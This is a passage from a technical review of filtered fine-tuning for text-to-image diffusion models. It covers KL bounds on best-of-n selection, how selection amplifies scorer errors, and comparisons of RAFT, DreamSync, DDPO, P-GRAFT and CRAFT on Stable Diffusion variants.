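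Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that this distance limits how much the average score can rise. If the base model's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method can raise the average score by more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The table below compares this limit with the actual gains from selection when scores follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations.

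| Selection rule | Share kept | KL cost in nats | Rise in average score | Largest possible rise at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 25% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Best of 10 | 10% | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| Top tenth | 10% | 2.30 | 1.75 | 2.15 |
| Best of 100 | 1% | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |

Best-of-$n$ comes within about 10% of the ceiling throughout. The threshold does worse because some of its KL comes from sharply separating images that score almost the same. Going from 4 candidates to 100 takes 25 times as much sampling and almost six times the KL, but the gain in score is only about two and a half times as large.

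*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which many papers treat as the exact KL divergence of the best-of-$n$ distribution from the model's original distribution, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even if selection always returns the good one, the divergence is only $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. Mroueh extends the bound to continuous outputs and gives conditions for equality, chiefly that the scores vary continuously.

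A reward model that outputs a finely graded number nearly meets that condition, but a pass-or-fail checker such as GenEval's object detector does not. If half of the images for a prompt pass, and the developer picks one at random when several pass, then the KL divergence from best-of-10 selection is about 0.69 nats rather than 1.40. Using more than 10 candidates changes almost nothing because the checker cannot rank the images that pass.

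### Final images and denoising paths

A reinforcement learning algorithm that penalises KL has to estimate it during training. That is easy for an autoregressive model. A diffusion model, however, reaches its final image $x_0$ through a series of noisier images, and many different series can end at the same one. The probability of $x_0$ is a sum over all of them:

$$P(x_0)=\int P(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

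Each factor is a simple Gaussian, but with 40 steps the integral runs over 40 full-sized latents. A flow model can generate without random steps, so each starting noise leads to one image. That removes the integral over paths, but computing the probability then means tracking how the sampler stretches and squeezes the space around the image at every step, which also takes a lot of computation. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still treats the final image's likelihood as intractable for both kinds of model.

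Reinforcement learning methods therefore penalise something they can compute, the KL of the whole denoising path. The objective that Uehara and colleagues set out adds up, over all the steps, how far the tuned model's step differs from the base model's step at the same point. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) has the same step-by-step penalty for methods that adjust only the sampler. The path penalty is never smaller than the KL of the final images, because

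$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{final images})+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths to a given final image})\big]$$

The last term measures changes in the model's intermediate steps. It would penalize a model that produced exactly the same teapots as before by different steps, although no user could see the change. Passaro and colleagues make this objection to the usual penalty, which is a squared difference between the tuned and original networks' directions. They kept that penalty for stability but added a reward term that acts on the final images. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the combination matched the scores of models trained with the usual penalty alone and increased diversity by up to 29%.

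In theory, the two kinds of penalty can produce the same distribution of final images. Uehara and colleagues prove that an exact solution to the path problem produces $Q^*$. However, their proof allows training to change the distribution of the starting noise, and most samplers draw that noise from a fixed Gaussian. With this distribution fixed, training can favour the better images reachable from each starting point but cannot make the promising starting points more common, so the result is a distorted version of $Q^*$. Anil and colleagues cite this problem, known as initial value function bias, as a reason to prefer filtering.

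Keeping the best of 4 images limits the training images' KL divergence from the base distribution to at most 0.64 nats, whatever the generator's architecture, and doesn't require computing any image's probability. The ordinary loss then pairs those images with fresh noise and does not penalise the model for changing the path it takes from noise to image. The bound applies only to the training images, not to the generator after training. An undertrained network will stay closer to the base model, and one that memorises its training set may end up much further away. The KL of final images is hard to compute, so developers have to rely on indirect measures such as FID to tell which has happened.

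### When no candidate succeeds

For images that the base model rarely produces, the number of samples sets the limit. If the base model succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, then $N$ independent samples contain no success with probability

$$(1-p)^N$$

At $p=0.001$, a hundred samples all fail about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one success requires about $3/p$ samples, or 3,000 here. At the 1.75 seconds per image that Bhatnagar measured, generating them takes almost an hour and a half of A100 time for a single prompt.

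Even when some candidates succeed, one ideal round of training on the best of $M$ raises the success rate $p$ by at most a factor of $M$, because the best candidate succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^M \le Mp$. With four candidates, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 rises to just under 4 in 1,000. Training only on successes would ideally raise the rate to 100%, but it requires enough successful images and moves the model a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from the original, or 6.9 nats in this example.

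Uehara and colleagues present reinforcement learning as a way to reach high-scoring images that the base model seldom generates. But any method that makes the generator always succeed on this prompt, including reinforcement learning, has to move it by at least the same 6.9 nats. Methods that compare each candidate with the average for its prompt also learn nothing from a batch in which every candidate fails a pass-or-fail test, because no candidate is better than the average. A graded score helps because it can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

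The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats each prompt separately while a network uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on correct pictures of two lemons and three apples might improve the network's pictures of five owls, even if no owl picture passed the filter. The formula cannot predict how much transfer will occur.

### How selection amplifies the scorer's errors

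So far the score has stood for quality. Suppose instead that it is the sum of true quality and an error,

$$S=V+X$$

and that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score's standard deviation is then $\sqrt2$. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution lies 1.42 standard deviations above the mean on average, so picking the best of eight raises the score by $1.42\times\sqrt2\approx2.0$. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so they also contribute equally to this rise. Quality improves by 1.0, and the other 1.0 is error.

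The base model's images had an average error of zero. The kept images have an average error of 1.0, so the generator trains on images that the scorer overrates. For other error sizes, the share of the rise that reflects quality is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

and the best of eight gives these averages:

| Standard deviation of the error | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Rise in error |
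|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 0.64 | 2.55 |

The least accurate scorer produces the largest rise in score and the smallest rise in quality, so a bigger gain in the training reward is not evidence of a better result. Choosing from more candidates does not increase the share of the gain that comes from quality. When the scorer's errors are as large as the differences in quality, picking the best of 100 candidates raises the score by 3.5, and half of that rise is still error.

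In the original example, a second scorer with independent errors would measure a rise of only 1.0, the true improvement. This is why people test on a held-out reward. But if the two scorers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second scorer would measure a rise of 1.5, overstating the improvement by half.

The generator learns the scorer's errors more easily when they follow a pattern. If the scorer overrates saturated colours, for example, the kept images share a visible trait that the network can easily learn. Errors that follow no pattern are harder to learn from a few thousand images, and some may average out. The formula assumes a perfect fit, so it counts both kinds of error in full.

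The normal distribution also understates the risk of rare, extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens as a threshold on $S$ rises. If the error is independent of quality and has light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted outputs keeps rising. If the error has much heavier tails than quality, the average quality eventually falls back to that of the base model, because the highest scores come almost entirely from extreme errors.

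Suppose a scorer is perfect except that it gives one image in a thousand, regardless of quality, between 10 and 100 extra points. The highest-scoring of 10 images has this glitch 1% of the time, and choosing it raises quality by about 1.5 on average. With 100 images, the gain is about 2.3. With 1,000, the chosen image has the glitch 63% of the time, and the gain drops to about 1.2. With 10,000, the image with the largest glitch nearly always wins, and the gain is close to zero.

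Ranking a small batch limits how common glitches can become. Selecting the best of 4 makes them at most four times as common, so they make up no more than 0.4% of the training set, however many points they add to the score. The exponential formula for $Q^*$ has no such cap. With $\alpha=1$ it improves the normal images about as much as the best of 4 does, but more than 95% of its probability goes to glitches. Reward-weighted fine-tuning with exponential weights has the same weakness. A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed errors a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original model, by producing extreme outputs very rarely. These results lend some support to Dong and colleagues' suspicion that using only the order of the scores makes filtering more robust, at least for small batches.

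Kwa and colleagues suggest a bounded or light-tailed reward as a remedy. Squeezing existing scores into a range from 0 to 1 would not change how a filter ranks candidates, so the scorer itself has to make fewer extreme mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language and found scores consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors also have light tails. Image scorers could differ.

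They also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and dependence can do more damage than noise. Suppose a scorer overrates glossy images, which tend to have less correct detail. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, picking the best of eight raises the score by 2.3 but lowers quality by 0.2. A developer who watched only the training reward would see a slightly larger gain than in the original example, where the images improved.

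## Early training experiments on Stable Diffusion, 2023 and 2024

Nearly all the early training experiments started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. These models often drew the wrong number of objects and gave people misshapen limbs, so even a crude scorer could detect flaws to correct.

### Human labels as weights

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, tried to correct wrong counts, colours and backgrounds in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They made about 2,700 prompts by combining simple objects with numbers, colours and places, as in "two green dogs in a city". The model generated 27,528 images, and human labellers marked each one as a good or bad match for its prompt, or skipped it. Good and bad images were about equally common overall, but labellers approved 70% of the images for colour prompts and only 34% for counting prompts.

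The team then trained a small network on top of CLIP's image and text vectors to predict these labels. As an extra exercise, the network had to pick out an image's true prompt from altered versions, such as one with a blue dog in place of a red one. Its output, a number between 0 and 1, became a weight in the generator's loss:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[r(x,c)\,\ell_\theta(x,c)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,c)\big]$$

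The team added the second term, the ordinary loss on real images from LAION, to stop the generator from overfitting to its own narrow set of pictures.

For each of 120 test prompts, nine people compared four images from the tuned model with four from the original. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the tuned model's images matched the prompt better. The paper's headline gain of "up to 47%" seems to be this 50% minus the roughly 3% that the original won as clearly. It is a margin in votes, not a 47% increase in correct images. The tuned model did about as well on tigers, wolves and other objects missing from the labelled set.

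Image fidelity fell, and the size of the drop depended on what else was in the training set. The FID scores below measure the difference between generated images and photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned images.

| Training images | FID (lower is better) | Average reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
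| labelled and unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| the same, plus real images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the labelled images alone nearly doubled the FID. Adding 16,000 unlabelled images and a sample of real ones reversed more than three quarters of that increase without lowering the reward. The rewards in the table come from the same scorer that weighted the training images, so their rise shows only that training raised the score it was meant to raise. Human raters hardly noticed the remaining loss of fidelity. The original model won clearly in 15% of comparisons and the tuned model in 10%, though individual votes slightly favoured the tuned model.

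Some of the tuned model's images were oversaturated. Lee and colleagues thought this was probably because similar images had ranked highly in the training data. The labellers had mainly judged whether a picture matched its prompt, so the labels did not penalise overly strong colours.

Much of the gain was available without training. When the team drew 16 images per prompt from the original model and kept the four with the highest scores, these clearly beat random images on prompt match in 46% of comparisons, with no loss of fidelity. Compared directly with these selected images, the tuned model's images were still better on prompt match, with 20% clear wins to 10%, but worse on fidelity, with 3% to 20%. Selection takes four times as much computation per image at generation time, which is the usual reason to prefer training.

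Later results supported adding real images to the training data more than they supported reward weighting. Xu and colleagues tried reward weighting on prompts from real users a few months later, and people preferred the original model. But the team kept the practice of also training on real images, which they drew from the same 625,000-image subset of LAION.

### Selecting from images that users had already made

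In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) took their candidate images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion on Discord. This saved the computation needed to generate new ones. They scored the images with the Human Preference Score (HPS), the predecessor of HPSv2. HPS is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on choices that Discord users had made between images for the same prompt.

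Their selection rule kept the best image for a prompt only if it scored far enough above the others. Each of the $n$ images received a share proportional to $e^{\text{HPS}}$, with the shares adding up to one, and the best image's share had to exceed $2/n$. With four images, it had to exceed one half, which required a lead of about 1.1 points if the other three tied. With two images, it had to exceed one, which is impossible, so those prompts contributed no images.

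The same rule in reverse picked out images that were clearly worse than the rest. Plain filtered fine-tuning would discard these, but Wu and colleagues put the words "Weird image." in front of their captions and trained on them too. The full training set contained 37,572 preferred images, 21,108 non-preferred ones and 200,231 real ones. When the tuned model generates an image, the sampler uses "Weird image." as a negative prompt. At every step, it compares the network's predictions for the user's prompt and the negative prompt and moves away from the second, which steers the output away from features of the rejected images.

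Five people compared the tuned model with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 100 prompts, and the majority preferred the tuned model's image for 72 of them. The gains were largest where the original had obvious faults, and images that were already good hardly improved. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the tuned model had also trained on 200,000 attractive real images and used a negative prompt. The team trained another model on the real images alone, but compared it with the full method only through example pictures.

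When Wu and colleagues introduced HPSv2 three months later, they used it to retest the tuned model, because the first HPS had helped to choose the training images and so could not provide a fair test. The tuned model scored higher in all four styles, but the improvement appeared modest. The largest gain was for paintings, from 26.66 to 27.24, and the smallest was for photographs, from 27.27 to 27.60.

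### RAFT on ten prompts

The image experiments in the RAFT paper were much smaller than its language experiments. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works well at 512 by 512 pixels but poorly at 256 by 256, and Dong and colleagues tried to restore its performance at the smaller size. Their training prompts were the ten category names of CIFAR-10, an image-recognition dataset, such as "airplane" and "frog". They used scores from the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward.

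Scores improved for these ten words and for the names of other objects. DDPO, the reinforcement learning method, reached similar scores but took 415 minutes on one A40 GPU, while RAFT took 8.4. This shows that filtering can quickly restore an ability that a generator has partly lost. It is weaker evidence that filtering can improve a generator that already works well, because at the smaller size almost any set of decent pictures might have helped.

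Dong and colleagues used the aesthetic predictor both to select training images and to evaluate the fine-tuned model. They also reported CLIPScore, but the predictor is built on CLIP, so both measures can easily miss the same flaws. In a second experiment, they used CLIP to make full-resolution images match their prompts better, but reported the results only as example images.

### Four methods with the same scorer

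Xu and colleagues compared these three approaches and their own method, ReFL, which back-propagates the reward through one randomly chosen late denoising step. All the runs started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, used ImageReward as the scorer and had the same learning rate. People ranked the images for 466 prompts from real users and 90 deliberately difficult ones. The table shows how often each tuned model beat the original, so 50% means no improvement.

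| Method | Images used for training | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering with the "Weird image." label | 10,000 preferred, 10,000 non-preferred, 20,000 real | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Reward weighting | 20,000 generated, 20,000 real | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, first round | 10,000 selected from 100,000 | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| RAFT, second round | 10,000 selected from a new 100,000 | 30.9% | 33.0% |
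| RAFT, third round | 10,000 selected from a new 100,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| ReFL | images generated during training, plus real images | 58.8% | 58.5% |

RAFT made no difference on users' prompts after one round, and further rounds made the results steadily worse. Xu and colleagues blamed overfitting, and argued that a generator's own best images may still be poor when the prompts are hard. They also noted that the earlier experiments had used simpler prompts. The scorer, ImageReward, was probably not the main problem, because it could pick out images that people liked. In a separate test, it ranked 64 images from the untuned model, and people preferred its top choice 73.3% of the time.

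The reward-weighted run used ImageReward's scores as training weights. Because the scores can be negative, the team rescaled them to run from 0 for the worst image in the set to 1 for the best. If the scores spanned four standard deviations on either side of the average, an average image would have a weight of 0.5 and an image one standard deviation better would have 0.625, only a quarter more. The generator would then have been learning from something close to its unselected output. People liked its images less than the original generator's, so some of the harm may have come from the training settings rather than the selection. In a direct comparison, one round of RAFT beat reward weighting 68% of the time.

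Xu and colleagues similarly argued that reward weighting never fully removes the influence of bad images. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) makes the same point about exponential weights, which also stay positive. It instead gives below-average images a negative weight so that the generator moves away from them.

The methods shared settings, but the comparison was still somewhat uneven. RAFT apparently trained only on its selected images, while the other methods also used real images to limit drift. ReFL's inventors ran the test, and the raters ranked images in the same way as the annotators whose choices had trained ImageReward. ReFL's lead over labelled filtering was also small, with a 52% win rate in direct human comparisons.

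Later results on the collapse are mixed. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar in 2025 when they trained repeatedly on accepted images alone, but the model in *DreamSync* improved for three rounds in a row.

### DreamSync and the problem of shared judges

Unlike the RAFT runs that collapsed, *DreamSync* had a minimum standard, so a prompt with no good candidate added nothing to the training data, and it used two scorers that measured different things. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, answered the questions about each image's content, and VILA rated its visual appeal. Training used rank-128 LoRA and no real images.

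Some tests reused the models that had chosen the training images, and the table separates these from the independent tests. DSG1K is a set of 1,060 prompts with carefully checked questions, and PaLI is another vision-language model.

| Test | Judge | Was the judge also a filter? | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA, questions answered correctly | BLIP-2 | yes | 76.6% to 77.6% | 83.5% to 85.2% |
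| TIFA, images with every answer correct | BLIP-2 | yes | 33.6% to 35.3% | 45.5% to 49.2% |
| DSG1K, questions answered correctly | PaLI | no | 72.0% to 73.2% | 83.4% to 86.3% |
| Visual appeal | VILA | yes | 44.6 to 44.9 | 60.9 to 64.3 |
| ImageReward on DSG1K prompts | ImageReward | no | −0.22 to −0.05 | 0.70 to 0.84 |

SDXL also improved under independent evaluation. With PaLI instead of BLIP-2 answering the TIFA questions, its score rose from 90.1% to 92.0%, a slightly larger gain than with BLIP-2. The gain should have been smaller if SDXL had mainly learned to exploit BLIP-2's mistakes. In a human evaluation, three raters answered about eight questions on each of the 1,060 images, and the share of correct answers rose from 70.9% to 74.3%. The team had first tried asking which of two images matched the prompt better, but the raters disagreed too often for the answers to be useful.

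The evidence for visual appeal is weaker because VILA was both the filter and the main measure of the results. As a partial check, one experiment filtered with BLIP-2 alone. After a single round, SDXL's VILA score rose from 60.9 to 61.9, about as much as when VILA was the only filter. With both filters, it reached 62.8. Images that match their prompts may therefore also score higher on VILA, and at least part of the gain did not depend on selecting for high VILA scores.

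*DreamSync* also beat DPOK and DDPO, two reinforcement learning methods, on prompt match with Stable Diffusion 1.4. DPOK scored 70.3% on DSG1K and DDPO 70.0%, both below the untuned model's 72.0%. This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because the DPOK model in this comparison barely improved on ImageReward, the score DPOK was designed to raise. Its ImageReward on the TIFA prompts was 0.067, against 0.056 for the untuned model, so either it had trained very little or its training did not carry over to these prompts.

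The gains are small compared with the gap between generators. After three rounds, Stable Diffusion 1.4 still scored lower on TIFA questions than SDXL without fine-tuning. Some failures persisted through every round. When prompted for the eye of the planet Jupiter, SDXL first drew a human eye. It added more of Jupiter's features with each round but never got the picture fully right. In 2025, Anil and colleagues also improved Stable Diffusion 2 by filtering, though they measured the improvement with the same reward they used for training.

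### First doubts from reinforcement learning

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) asked in *DPOK* whether training on a fixed set of images was enough. In their supervised method, the base model generates the images once and is then trained on them, with each image weighted by its reward. In their reinforcement learning method, the current model keeps generating new images, ImageReward scores them, and a policy gradient updates the model.

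To make the comparison fairer, both methods received a KL penalty. In one version of the supervised method, the penalty amounts to adding a constant $\gamma$ to every reward before using it as a weight. With rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the better image counts nine times as much as the worse one. If $\gamma=1$, the weights become 1.9 and 1.1, and the better image counts only 1.7 times as much. A large $\gamma$ therefore keeps the tuned model closer to the base model's usual mix of images. A second version penalises differences between the tuned and original networks' denoising predictions.

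Reinforcement learning generally did better than supervised training on both prompt match and image quality. Fan and colleagues also reported that supervised training often made images oversaturated or less photorealistic, much as Lee's team had seen, and that the KL penalty could reduce this. They attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to its use of newly generated images, which let the reward model correct the current model's outputs, while a fixed dataset can only teach the generator to imitate good examples from the base model.

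The two methods differed in both the images they used and how they learned from them. The experiment cannot show whether a policy gradient would beat repeated filtered fine-tuning, because repeated filtered fine-tuning also generates new images in every round, and because the experiment used weights rather than a filter.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which Black, Janner and colleagues introduced DDPO, came closer to a fair test. Its version of reward weighting can alternate between generating images and training on them for many rounds. One variant keeps only images with a reward above a threshold, which the paper describes as equivalent to repeated filtered fine-tuning. According to Fan and colleagues, DDPO's results agreed with their own in that reinforcement learning raised the reward more than reward weighting did. This shows that DDPO is better at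 optimising the training reward, but doesn't by itself show that its images are better, since a stronger optimiser can also exploit a scorer's mistakes more thoroughly.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* also raises a theoretical objection to reward weighting. The usual justification applies to a model's log-likelihood, but the denoising loss is only a stand-in for that likelihood, so the method optimises the reward "very approximately". This objection is stronger against that justification than against filtering, because a network that perfectly fitted the distribution underlying its training set would still shift its outputs in the intended way, as the formulas for kept images imply. The practical question is how close a real network comes to that fit after a short run. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare the methods more directly, and some of them narrow the gap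 that these early papers found.

### When the base model is better than the training images

Diffusion-DPO normally trains on pairs of images, but the paper also tested training on the preferred images alone, using the ordinary diffusion loss. The preferences were human choices from the Pick-a-Pic web app, so this method is similar to filtered fine-tuning with people as the filter. It improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made SDXL worse. The paper's explanation is that most of the Pick-a-Pic images came from generators better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not as good as the finished SDXL.

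Choosing the better of two images is also a weak form of selection. The best-of-$n$ formula limits the shift in the distribution to at most $\log 2-\tfrac12\approx0.19$ nats, and the choice of generator can easily matter more. Even the rejected images might have been better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own, in which case anyone comparing the model before and after training would have attributed the gain to people's choices.

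The other early experiments share this problem to different degrees. A before-and-after test can show that people prefer the tuned model's images, at least for the tested prompts, but it cannot easily show why when the base model is weak. The improvement could come from selection, from attractive real images in the training set, or from more training at the right image size. Separating these causes requires a control run on randomly chosen candidates, like the one in Lambert's code.

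*DreamSync* is less exposed to this problem because its candidates came from the generator it was training. Without selection, those images would have given the generator little new to learn. SDXL gained more than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on every test in the table except ImageReward, where Stable Diffusion 1.4 gained slightly more. A stronger generator can produce better candidates for its own training, whereas a fixed collection such as Pick-a-Pic falls behind as generators improve.

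## Controlled comparisons with reinforcement learning and preference optimisation

An experiment that gave two training methods the same base model, prompts, scorer and amount of compute would show which one uses a reward better. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to this than the early experiments did, but their results seem to contradict one another. Training on selected images beat reinforcement learning on Stable Diffusion 2 and preference optimisation on SDXL, but it made the rewards collapse on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and changed almost nothing on BAGEL.

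### Filtering and DDPO on the same 1,600 prompts

Anil and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2 in both ways, using VQAScore as the reward and the 1,600 GenAI-Bench prompts for training. For filtered fine-tuning, they generated 100 images per prompt and kept the ten that scored highest. They then tested both tuned models on the training prompts and on two prompt sets that neither model had trained on. All scores below are VQAScores from 0 to 100, even for GenEval's prompts, so they are not comparable with the usual GenEval scores.

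| Model | GenAI-Bench (training prompts) | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| after DDPO | 65.7 | 68.0 | 72.1 |
| after filtered fine-tuning | 70.5 | 75.7 | 79.9 |
| after filtering, with the tuned model used for the first three quarters of the steps | 71.9 | 76.1 | 81.0 |
| SDXL, for comparison | 69.7 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The model fine-tuned on its highest-scoring outputs improved more on the unfamiliar prompts than on its training prompts, so what it learned generalised beyond the training set. It also overtook SDXL, a larger model.

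Filtering used more compute than DDPO in this comparison, with 160,000 generated images against 16,000 and about 8.5 million forward passes of the generator against 3.2 million. But the extra compute doesn't explain the result, because a much smaller filtered run, which kept the best of four images, gained 3.1 points with only about 0.37 million passes.

DDPO's own failure explains more of the result. It lowered the reward it was trained to raise, and Anil and colleagues tried several fixes. Larger updates raised the reward briefly before it collapsed after about 150 steps. A KL penalty stopped the collapse but left little improvement. Part of the problem may be that DDPO compared each image's reward with the average for a batch of different prompts. As with a global selection rule, a poor image of an apple can then outscore the best image of a teapot. A variant that kept a running average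 for each prompt trained most smoothly, but it also improved only modestly. The original DDPO experiments used at most 400 prompts, and Anil and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the method becomes unstable with more.

So the experiment shows that filtering is easier to get working on a large, varied set of prompts than a reinforcement learning method from 2023. The team also wrote its own version of PRDP, a 2024 method that turns the reinforcement learning objective into a supervised one, and saw no significant improvement. It did not test Flow-GRPO. The team used VQAScore both to select the training images and to evaluate the results, with no second scorer or human raters, so some of the 3.6 points may reflect VQAScore's errors. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the untuned model has a different score, 66.3, in another of the paper's tables.

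The gains are also small compared with how much higher the images selected for training scored than the average image. For a given prompt, the final score of an image that starts from pure noise has a variance of 0.0193 on a scale of 0 to 1, or a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best of four images would beat the average by about 14 points. The generator trained on those images improved by 3.1 points. The real scores are not normal and some prompts have little spread, so the training images' lead was probably smaller than 14 points. Even so, the generator seems to have learned only a fraction of the shift that a perfect fit to those images would give.

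### Tuning only the earlier steps

The best result in the table came from a variant called P-GRAFT (Partial GRAFT). While generating candidates, the program saves a partially denoised version of each image. The final image's score determines whether that version enters the training set, and the network then trains only on noise levels at least as high as that of the saved version. At generation time, the tuned network runs the first steps and the original network finishes the image. With LoRA, this only requires switching off the correction partway through.

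Anil and colleagues tried several switching points and also the reverse arrangement, in which the original network starts and the tuned one finishes. These are the GenAI-Bench scores when the training set held the best one of 100 images for each prompt:

| Steps that use the tuned network | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 66.3 |
| first quarter | 68.9 |
| first half | 71.0 |
| first three quarters | 71.8 |
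| all | 71.2 |
| last three quarters | 70.2 |
| last half | 68.1 |
| last quarter | 67.1 |

The first quarter of the steps accounts for about half of the full gain, and the last quarter on its own for about a seventh. Early steps determine the position and number of objects, which is mostly what VQAScore measures. After the first quarter of the steps, 41% of the variance in the final score remains, and after half of them, 20%.

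That explains why tuning the early steps works, but not why it beats tuning all of them. With a perfect fit it could not. The rise in the average score from selection is $\operatorname{Cov}(r,a)/Z$, where $r$ is the score and $a$ the acceptance probability, and the covariance splits into two parts at the switching point $x_t$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,a)=\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x_t],\,\mathbb{E}[a\mid x_t]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(r,a\mid x_t)\big]$$

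P-GRAFT gets only the gain from selection in the earlier steps. Selection in the later steps would add a second gain, which is never negative for a single prompt because better images are more likely to be accepted. If P-GRAFT still outperforms the fully tuned network, that network must be losing something to imperfect learning.

The paper describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A score attached to a very noisy image is a poor label, because the same noisy image could still turn out well or badly. That is the variance, and it grows with the noise. The bias is the network's learning error, which should shrink with the noise because the function to be learned gets simpler. For pure noise, the ideal denoising direction is a trivial formula. Let $H_0^t$ be the total squared distance between the ideal direction and that formula over noise levels from 0 to $t$, and $H_t^T$ the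 same total from $t$ up to the highest level $T$. The paper proves that

$$H_t^T\le\frac{e^{-2t}}{1-e^{-2t}}\,H_0^t$$

With the ranges split at $t=1$, where the image has faded to 37% of its original strength, the noisier range contains at most 16% as much structure as the cleaner one. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because the theorem measures the distance from a trivial formula, whereas fine-tuning starts from a network that already denoises well. A simpler target also doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

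An experiment with molecules supports the argument better. Halfway through denoising a molecule, 98% of the variance in its final stability remains, so the labels at that point are almost useless, and tuning only the first half of the steps had no effect. Tuning the first three quarters raised the share of stable molecules from 90.5% to 92.6%, while tuning all the steps reached only 90.8%, even with nine times as many rounds of sampling.

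The paper reports how much fidelity was lost to selection only for a third task, arranging boxes for text and figures on a page. The reward was how neatly the boxes lined up, and each of 20 sampling rounds kept the better half of 32,768 layouts. Full tuning cut the misalignment from 0.094 to 0.064 but raised the FID from 8.3 to 10.7, so the layouts looked less like real pages. P-GRAFT with three quarters of the steps beat full tuning on both measures, with a misalignment of 0.053 and an FID of 9.9. The paper gives no FID for the tuned image generators.

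### A hundred images against preference optimisation

CRAFT (Sun et al., March 2026) selects much more strictly. A language model rewrote 10,000 prompts, and the base model generated about 50,000 images from the originals and the rewrites. CRAFT kept a prompt if an image from one of its rewrites scored higher than the image from the original on all three of HPSv2.1, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, which left 2,312 images. It then trained on the 100 with the highest weighted sum of the three scores, about one in 500 of the images generated.

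CRAFT was compared with published preference-optimisation methods. Diffusion-DPO was trained on 851,293 image pairs, while SPO generates its own pairs at each denoising step. CRAFT did not use ImageReward or MPS for selection, so they serve as held-out rewards. The results below are for SDXL on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with compute given in H100 GPU-hours.

| Model | HPSv2.1 (used in selection) | ImageReward (held out) | MPS (held out) | GPU hours |
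|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 27.95 | 0.649 | 11.36 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 29.59 | 0.924 | 11.68 | 638 |
| SPO | 31.69 | 1.023 | 12.13 | 63 |
| ordinary fine-tuning on CRAFT's 100 images | 30.91 | 1.110 | not reported | about 24 |
| CRAFT | 32.18 | 1.308 | 12.53 | 24 |

CRAFT weights each image's loss by its advantage, which is how many standard deviations its score lies above the average for its prompt. The fourth row gives results without these weights, which is plain filtered fine-tuning. This achieved about 70% of CRAFT's gain on both HPSv2.1 and ImageReward. It beat Diffusion-DPO on both metrics and SPO on only one.

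The held-out scores make crude reward hacking less likely, but ImageReward and MPS were trained on the same kind of human choices as two of the three scorers used for selection, so they may miss the same flaws. Results on GenEval, which uses an object detector, were more mixed. SDXL's overall score rose from 55.1 to 58.0, slightly ahead of the rival methods. Its score for drawing two objects together rose from 71.0 to 86.4, but its counting score fell from 42.8 to 36.9. None of the scorers used for selection counts objects, so there is little reason to expect filtering with them to preserve that skill. Participants in a user study also preferred CRAFT.

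It is less clear that choosing the top 100 mattered. Sun and colleagues compared several ways of drawing from the 2,312 images that had passed the first filter:

| Training images | Training steps | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 highest-scoring | 200 | 33.23 | 1.138 |
| 500 at random | 500 | 33.10 | 1.110 |
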